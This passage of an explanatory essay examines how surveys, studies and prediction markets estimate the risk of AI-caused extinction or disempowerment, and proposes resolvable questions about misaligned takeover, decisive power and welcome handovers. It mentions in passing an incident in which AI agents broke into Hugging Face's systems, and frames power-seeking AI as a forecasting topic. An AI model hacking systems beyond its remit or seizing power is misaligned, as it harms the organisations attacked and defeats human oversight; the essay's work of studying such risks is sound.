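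Answers to another question in the same survey suggest the opposite. Researchers assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100% among its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 9% to effects that were "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average for extinction or similar disempowerment was 16.2%, without the assumption that such machines would exist. If all the disempowerment they had in mind were extremely bad, the second average should not be so much higher than the first.

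Some respondents may therefore have counted disempowerment that they did not consider extremely bad. The format could also explain the gap, because people dividing 100% among several outcomes may assign less to the worst one. The median answer to both questions was 5%. Grace and colleagues took this similarity as a sign that respondents mostly had extinction or severe disempowerment in mind when they thought of extremely bad outcomes, but the means fit that interpretation less well.

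### The median doubles to 10%

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, also gives a median of 10% and rounds the mean to 18%.

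The change is smaller than the doubled median suggests. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in responses can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers answered 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. In 2024, 51% did so across the three versions combined.

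Both articles also appeared after Coxon's resignation had put extinction in the news. Portfolio warned readers that the 10% covers permanent loss of power as well as extinction. SMARTmania also described the full event in its text, but its headline was about the chance of human extinction.

Researchers answered the survey a year and a half before the Hugging Face break-in, so their answers can't reflect it. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, compared with 15% in 2023. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds respondents through academic publications and those companies now publish less.

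### A Harvard audience

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and their mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

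These figures are far higher than the 5% median from AI researchers in 2023, but Kestin and Soares changed the question in two ways. First, they told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This makes the forecast conditional and excludes futures in which governments step in. Such a condition can change an estimate substantially, as it did in Christiano's estimates of takeover with and without efforts to prevent it.

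Second, respondents chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. The lowest was "under 5%", so someone who put the risk at one in a million would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 4%. To calculate the mean, Kestin and Soares treated both as 2.5%.

The audience was also very different from a sample of AI researchers. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and many of the roughly 180 who came did not complete both surveys. Kestin and Soares list all these differences, along with the two years of AI progress between the surveys, but don't try to separate their effects.

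The before-and-after comparison is more informative because the same people answered the same question both times. Of the 89 respondents, 29 moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the topic, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down.

Even this comparison may mix two effects. Soares argues that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so listeners might come away thinking that disaster is more likely, or they might have a clearer idea of what "severe disempowerment" means. The survey can't separate these effects. As Kestin and Soares acknowledge, social pressure may also have affected the answers, although these were anonymous.

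*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the original AI Impacts question. The paper cautions that the answers aren't independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, including published surveys of experts. If so, the models' figure reflects whatever mix of interpretations the survey respondents had, and adds no new evidence about the risk.

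### The case for broad questions

One advantage of broad questions is that they keep a survey short. The AI Impacts survey takes researchers about 15 minutes and also covers AI progress, safety research and everyday harms. A full set of separate questions about extinction, coups, handovers and misaligned takeovers would take up much of that time. A longer survey might also put off the people least interested in catastrophe, leaving a more worried sample.

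Broad questions also let researchers track opinion over time. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) states that almost all of that year's questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. If the designers had improved the wording each time, nobody could tell whether the answers changed because of new opinions or the new wording.

The broad event is also close to what many people fear. Someone who wants to know whether their grandchildren will be alive and free may not care about the difference between AI killing people and permanently enslaving them. A question about extinction alone would omit much of what worries this person, as the institute's catastrophe question omitted most of what worried Greenblatt.

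More detailed wording can also introduce errors. When AI Impacts specified loss of control, respondents gave higher probabilities, even though the event was narrower. Splitting one question into six gives respondents six vivid scenarios, and the probabilities they assign might add up to more than they would give for the original question.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* also answers several common criticisms of the survey. The designers tested their questions by having people think aloud while answering, which should have exposed the worst misunderstandings. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that the 5% didn't come mainly from a concerned minority. It doesn't show that respondents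 agreed on what disempowerment means, and people who have barely thought about the subject seem especially unlikely to have decided whether it includes a handover.

A broad event can be clear if its parts are clearly defined. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, define each part of their existential outcome separately. They use "disempowerment" to mean that humans permanently lose both meaningful influence and the means of restoring it. A respondent would know to count an irrevocable handover that left people without influence, even if it turned out well. These definitions remove much of the ambiguity, but the total probability would still include futures that some people welcome, so it would be a poor measure of danger.

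### What the broad answers can support

The answers do set an upper limit on the probability respondents give to extinction. The event includes extinction under any interpretation of disempowerment, so a consistent respondent can't give extinction alone a higher probability than their answer. If every respondent is consistent, the same limit applies to the medians, and the 2024 survey implies that the sample's median probability of extinction from AI is at most 10%. The survey sets no lower limit, so the median could be 9% or 0.1%.

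The same reasoning is weaker for misaligned takeover. Respondents might not count a takeover by AI systems with alien goals if humans remained rich and comfortable, because they don't consider that outcome similar to extinction. Their probability of misaligned takeover could then be higher than their answer.

Broad questions can also test sweeping claims about opinion. AI Impacts mentions the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, which, if true, would be a good reason for the public to relax. Thousands of researchers gave probabilities that contradict this belief, and the ambiguity of "disempowerment" is very unlikely to account for all of their answers. The difference between 5% and 10% hardly matters for this purpose, and AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

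Changes over time are informative as long as respondents keep reading the question the same way. They probably did between 2022 and 2023, when the results barely moved. That may change as more researchers think about deliberately handing power to AI. If they come to see a handover as likely and attractive, some will start counting it in their answers and others will start deliberately excluding it. The median could then rise or fall without anyone changing their mind about the danger. AI Impacts could check for this by keeping the old question and asking a random subset of respondents afterward whether they counted a handover that people would welcome.

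## How to write a set of separate questions that can be resolved

Someone who wants the probability of a misaligned takeover has to ask about it separately from welcome handovers. The six draft questions below cover most of the disputed outcomes, though their dates and thresholds are arbitrary.

### Draft wording

- **Capability.** By December 31, 2045, will AI systems exist that outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour?
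- **Misaligned action.** Within ten years of that capability arriving, will AI systems cause at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in direct damage in one incident, through actions that neither their developers nor their users intended?
- **Decisive power.** Within twenty years of the capability arriving, will AI systems control the armed forces, police and financial systems of countries that produce 90% of world output, so firmly that most people there could not take control back if they tried?
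- **Who directs the systems.** If so, answer "obedient to a few" if a group of fewer than 10,000 people can change what the systems do. Otherwise, answer "endorsed" if most of the people they displaced would approve of how they use their power, and "misaligned" if not.
- **Deaths and extinction.** If the systems are misaligned, will more than half of the people then alive die as a result within twenty years? Will the human population fall below 5,000 in that time?
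- **Disempowerment without misaligned action.** If the capability arrives but AI systems don't gain decisive power, will most people still permanently lose any effective say over laws and the economy within the same twenty years, although every AI system does what its developers and users intend?

The capability question uses LEAP's definition of AGI without the requirement that the AI be commercially available, because a system that a laboratory uses only internally can still do harm. The deadlines for the later questions are counted from the date the capability arrives, so forecasters allow the same amount of time for things to go wrong whether they expect the capability early or late.

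Forecasters also need to know what else to assume about the future. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, discusses two options for a similar question. Forecasters can imagine a median scenario for regulation, safety work and so on, which is easier, but each forecaster will imagine a different one. Or they can average over all the scenarios they consider possible, which is harder but better defined. Answers that will be multiplied together have to be averages, because the chain rule uses the probability over every way the condition could come true.

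For misaligned action, the designer has to decide what counts as damage. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a question that counts each death as $10 million and excludes falls in share prices caused by a damaged reputation. The exclusion matters because, as one reader pointed out, technology shares lost roughly $1 trillion when the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI suddenly became popular.

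The question also has to exclude misuse without excluding too much else. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, on the mostly play-money prediction market Manifold, counts only actions that operators could not reasonably have predicted, and leaves out incidents where they knew of the risk and ignored it. That rule excludes much of the misaligned action people have warned about. OpenAI now knows that its agents may break into other companies' systems, so a deadly repeat of the Hugging Face incident might not count.

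The decisive-power question doesn't assume misaligned action, because people could also hand power over or use obedient AI to seize it. It is therefore broader than an AI takeover and includes cases where a few people hold power through AI systems that obey them. Whether the outcome counts as "endorsed" depends on the people who were displaced. This avoids a weakness in Greenblatt's wording about intended successors, under which the views of a dictator who appointed the AI could decide the answer.

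### One forecaster's answers

Here is how an invented forecaster might answer the questions about takeover.

| Event | Her probability, given the condition | Futures out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives | 60% | 600 |
| AI systems hold decisive power, given capability | 40% | 240 |
| The systems are misaligned, given that they hold power | 50% | 120 |
| They obey a few people, given that they hold power | 20% | 48 |
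| The people they displaced endorse them, given that they hold power | 30% | 72 |
| Humans die out, given that misaligned systems hold power | 25% | 30 |

Her "probability of doom" depends on which event the person asking has in mind.

| Event | Assuming nothing | Assuming capability arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems take power and humans die out | 3% | 5% |
| Misaligned systems take power | 12% | 20% |
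| Misaligned systems, or a few people with obedient ones, take power | 16.8% | 28% |
| AI systems hold power that most people can't take back | 24% | 40% |

All eight figures follow from the same beliefs, though the largest is more than thirteen times the smallest. The 24% includes 7.2 percentage points for futures that most of the displaced people would endorse. The 3% covers only one route to extinction, since a small group with obedient AI might also kill everyone else and then die out.

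None of these figures includes disempowerment without misaligned action. The question about that outcome applies to the 360 futures in which the capability arrives but AI systems don't gain decisive power. If she gave it a 10% chance in those futures, that would add 36 futures and raise her total for people losing power in ways they would not endorse from 16.8% to 20.4%.

### Checking that the answers fit together

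**An outcome can't be more probable than a broader outcome that includes it.** Forecasters often break this rule. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found that Manifold traders gave a 56% chance of AI killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance of it killing at least 1,000, in markets with fewer than 15 traders each. Checking for such violations can also reveal editing mistakes. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives a 3.39% chance that AI nearly wipes out humanity by 2100, but a chance of about 1.9% that anything does. The author seems to have updated the table and left an older sentence unchanged.

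Survey software can check for inconsistent probabilities as people answer. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked forecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and how likely it would be if some earlier event happened. The survey prompted forecasters to revise their answers if the chance of the earlier event multiplied by the chance of extinction given that event exceeded the overall chance of extinction.

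A related check is that the overall probability must lie between the probability if an event happens and the probability if it doesn't. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market on whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive before 2100, almost entirely fails this check. Traders put the chance at 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall chance can't exceed 13%. But they put it at 45% if developers shut down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 and 13% if they don't, so the overall chance must be at least 13%. Both limits can hold only if revenue is certain to double at that rate and a shutdown is certain not to happen. However, 12 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a shutdown at 70% in *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?*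 The contradiction probably persisted because hardly anyone had traded on the Manifold market.

**The branches' probabilities must add up to 100%.** The three answers about who directs the systems meet this requirement (50%, 20% and 30%), and their wording leaves no gap between them. McCaslin and colleagues applied the same check to 16 scenarios, which covered every combination of four possible events. They made sure that each of their seven superforecasters gave probabilities totalling 100%, and the form then displayed the overall extinction risk that the answers implied.

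The average risk in this exercise was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in a survey about seven months earlier. Two people had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise may have changed their minds. But those two changes could raise the average to only about 0.8%. The rest of the increase may come from averaging the scenarios' probabilities separately from the risk within each scenario, because multiplying those averages can give a different result from averaging each person's overall estimate.

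**The overall estimate needs its own question.** The designer should ask it before the questions about each step, so that the forecaster can't just multiply her answers. Suppose she first says there is a 6% chance that misaligned systems take power and humans die out, but her later answers multiply to 3%. To reach 6% by changing one answer, she would have to double it, to 80% for decisive power, 100% for misalignment or 50% for extinction. She couldn't double her capability figure, because it would become 120%.

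She might decide that 50% for extinction is closer to what she believes, or that 6% was too high. She might also realize that her 6% included a few people killing everyone with obedient AI. Then the two figures describe different events, and she can keep both. She could also check whether she answered each step as if the earlier ones had happened, since steps often share a cause. Publishing both the original and revised figures lets readers see how much the reconciliation changed.

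### Who decides what happened

People could resolve the capability and misaligned-action questions by looking at test results and incident reports. But nobody would be left to collect on a correct forecast of extinction. Traders who think extinction is likely therefore have no reason to hold a bet on it until the end, while those who bet against it will be paid if they survive.

Yudkowsky tried to get around this with a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. The market closes in 2027 with no winner, but traders can profit before then if they buy and the price rises. It therefore rewards people for predicting what other traders will come to believe. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reported a price of 13% for this market and 5% for a nearly identical one that doesn't close early. The different incentives could explain the gap, but Yudkowsky's market may also have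 attracted people who share his views.

Distant deadlines weaken traders' incentives even when they expect to survive. Manifold's prices for extinction by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all 12% or 13%. The prices are more likely this close because few people want to tie up their money for that long than because traders see almost no risk in the ninety years after 2060.

"Endorsed" has no observable test. A poll taken after AI systems gained power would measure approval among survivors, who might be afraid of the systems or depend on them for all their information. Systems that control the police could also falsify the result. The designer can instead specify a hypothetical, such as what people would have said beforehand if they had known everything that was coming, but nobody can run that poll.

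A **resolution council** is a panel of named experts who decide questions that have no objective source. It can also judge whether something was possible even if nobody did it. For example, someone in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 AI would be able to reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. If nobody had built such a system, the forecast would be wrong on a literal reading, but experts could still judge that existing methods would have worked. Some questions in *AI safety forecasting questions* resolve to such a council's best estimate. One asks whether an AI will persuade a person to commit a crime for the AI's own purposes, and the council would answer with a probability instead of a yes or no.

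Councils are less useful for the questions that matter most here. The same list includes a question about how much extinction risk comes from a training run much larger than GPT-4's, with the caveat that a council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. After a takeover, the members might be dead, deceived or afraid. A council is still worth having for the decisive-power question, where the evidence might be public but its meaning disputed. Before anyone forecasts, the members could rule on test cases, such as a coup with obedient AI or a government that always follows its AI advisers, so that forecasters know how the council reads the wording.

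### Forecasting what other people will say

Another method is to ask forecasters what a group will say about the risk at a date when the group can still be surveyed. Metaculus (2018) asks whether its users will still predict in 2040 that AI poses a global catastrophic risk, and 145 forecasters put the chance at 85%. People can score this question sixty years before a question about 2100, but it measures future opinion, which may be wrong.

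LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress asked forecasters what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute used this method so that it could score the forecasts, since the panelists' choices can be counted even if people disagree about which scenario happened. The institute at first misreported the answers as the probability of each scenario.

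A hypothetical example shows how far the predicted share can diverge from the probability. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, he expects 80% of the panel to say so, and if it isn't, he expects 10% to call it rapid.

| What he forecasts | His answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that progress is rapid | 20% |
| The average share of panelists who say "rapid" | 24% |
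| The median share of panelists who say "rapid" | 10% |

The average is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. The institute penalizes squared errors, so his best answer to LEAP's question is 24%. If it penalized absolute errors, his best answer would be 10%. Few people are likely to work this out in the middle of a long survey. The description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one respondent later said he had given the chance of each scenario instead.

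The institute corrected its report, but nobody can tell how many panelists answered a different question from the one on the page. The institute could have avoided the problem by asking separately for the chance of rapid progress, which it would not score, and for a forecast of what the panel will say, which it would score. A designer could treat the decisive-power question the same way, asking how likely the event is and, separately, how likely the council is to say it has happened.

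### Conditional trees

Researchers can also leave the distant question unscored and look for earlier events that should change people's answers to it. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. The interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone whose suggestion became one of the most valuable questions.

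The team turned these suggestions into 75 questions with written criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The team then put the most promising questions, and a few chosen for comparison, into longer surveys of the same superforecasters and 11 experts who were worried about AI.

McCaslin and colleagues then scored how informative each question was. Let U be extinction and c the earlier event. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is

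H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when the event is certain or impossible and highest at 50%. The score is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that learning the answer would remove on average:

score = 1 − (P(c) × H(P(U|c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U|not c))) / H(P(U)).

A question scores 0% if its answer would change nothing and 100% if it would settle whether extinction happens. A question about a dramatic event can score low if the event is very unlikely. The table gives the average scores for five of the questions.

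| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI causes "administrative disempowerment" | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system that sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
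| By 2070, no aligned AGI exists | 0.4% | 14.7% |

For events due by 2030, questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting sites. The ranking within the list is much less reliable, since only four to six experts answered each question and none of the differences between the superforecasters' scores was statistically significant. The first round of filtering may also have removed good questions. Colleagues of the researchers stood in for the experts in that round, and a question picked at random from the bottom half of the list later came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

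The experts' top question also has an ambiguous condition. "No aligned AGI" is true if all AGI is misaligned or if nobody has built AGI. On average, the experts thought a yes answer would make extinction more likely, while the superforecasters thought it would make extinction less likely, probably because they took it as a sign that AGI had not arrived. Adding "given that AGI exists" would separate the two cases.

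The shutdown question has a different ambiguity, which is what counts as disabling an AI system. Its list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking, so the Hugging Face break-in might qualify, but people could disagree about whether stopping a group of agents is enough when the underlying model remains intact.

### "Administrative disempowerment"

The second question in the table ranked first among the 2030 questions in both groups. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* reproduces the criteria. The answer is yes if AI systems do any one of five things:

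- keep 1% of a country's people from a non-trivial part of their money for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth 0.5% of its GDP for as long
- prevent 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy
- restrict the travel of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict more than 10% of the population's access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for three months
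- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year.

A government could meet the fourth criterion by using AI to block legal news sites. The AI would be doing what officials told it, and they could switch it off. One commenter objected that most people would expect "administrative disempowerment" to mean something more like AI taking over a national government.

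The question's high score among superforecasters came almost entirely from one person. This forecaster put the probability of the event at 0.5% and the probability of extinction at 0.1%, rising to 10% if the event happened. The formula gives these answers a score of 25%. The average score of all eight was 3.6%, so the other seven must have averaged only about 0.5%. Those seven thought the event was much more likely (18% on average), but supposing it happened hardly changed their estimates of extinction. That makes sense if they were imagining ordinary automated bureaucracy.

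Manifold's traders put the event at 34%. They gave extinction a 34% chance if the event happens and 8% if it doesn't, which is a very large difference given that an internet filter could meet the event's criteria. Some traders may have been responding to the event's label rather than its criteria, though trading was too thin to support much of a conclusion. Requiring that the country's government tried and failed to lift the restriction would bring the criteria closer to the label. A "yes" resolution would then be an early warning of AI systems holding power that people can't take back.

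### Metaculus's Ragnarök series

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) is a chain of conditional forecasts. The first question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), covers any fall of that size within five years. The second is whether AI will be the cause if such a catastrophe occurs, and the third is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will kill at least 95% of people. Multiplying the first two probabilities gives the chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying all three gives the chance of near extinction from AI.

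The table gives the community's answers at several dates. The October 2024 answers come from a copy of Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, and the second row uses the figures in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*. The last row combines the newest value available for each question: August 2025 for the first, June 2026 for Metaculus' question about the cause, and November 2025 for its question about near extinction.

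| Date | Population falls 10% | AI is the cause, given that | 95% die, given an AI catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Near extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | not available | 35% | 65% | not available | not available |
| Undated | 33% | 40% | 50% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 28% | 22% | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| Newest values | 35% | 25% | 30% | 8.8% | 2.6% |

The separate answers show which belief changed. According to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, the chance of near extinction from AI more than doubled between June 2022 and September 2023, from 1.56% to 3.39%. Nearly all of the increase came from the chance of an AI catastrophe, which rose from 3.06% to 6.16%. The chance that such a catastrophe would be nearly total barely moved, from 51% to 55%. (These figures give more weight to users with better records, so they aren't directly comparable with the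 table.)

Unlike the draft questions above, the series has no capability condition, and its definition of an AI catastrophe covers any catastrophe that results mainly from deploying AI, which could include misuse. Because it counts deaths, it misses any takeover that leaves more than 90% of people alive. If two catastrophes happened before 2100, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an AI disaster in 2060, the question about the cause might resolve on the war, and the chain would then leave out the AI disaster.

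Forecasters have little reason to keep their answers up to date. The question about near extinction closes on December 31, 2099, and Metaculus plans to resolve it in June 2101. One user joked that the best strategy on such questions is to give the lowest probability allowed, because nobody will care about the score if humanity dies out. Another replied that hardly anyone would live to collect the points. A third estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a user would be alive and still care, and that Metaculus would still exist.

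If that is roughly right, users have almost no incentive either to game the question or to answer it accurately. Weighting people by their records helps only a little, because even excellent forecasters are imperfectly suited to long-term questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns of this problem. Between October 2024 and August 2025, the forecast chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people fell from 65% to 22%. With incentives this weak, a change in who was answering could explain the drop as easily as any news about AI.
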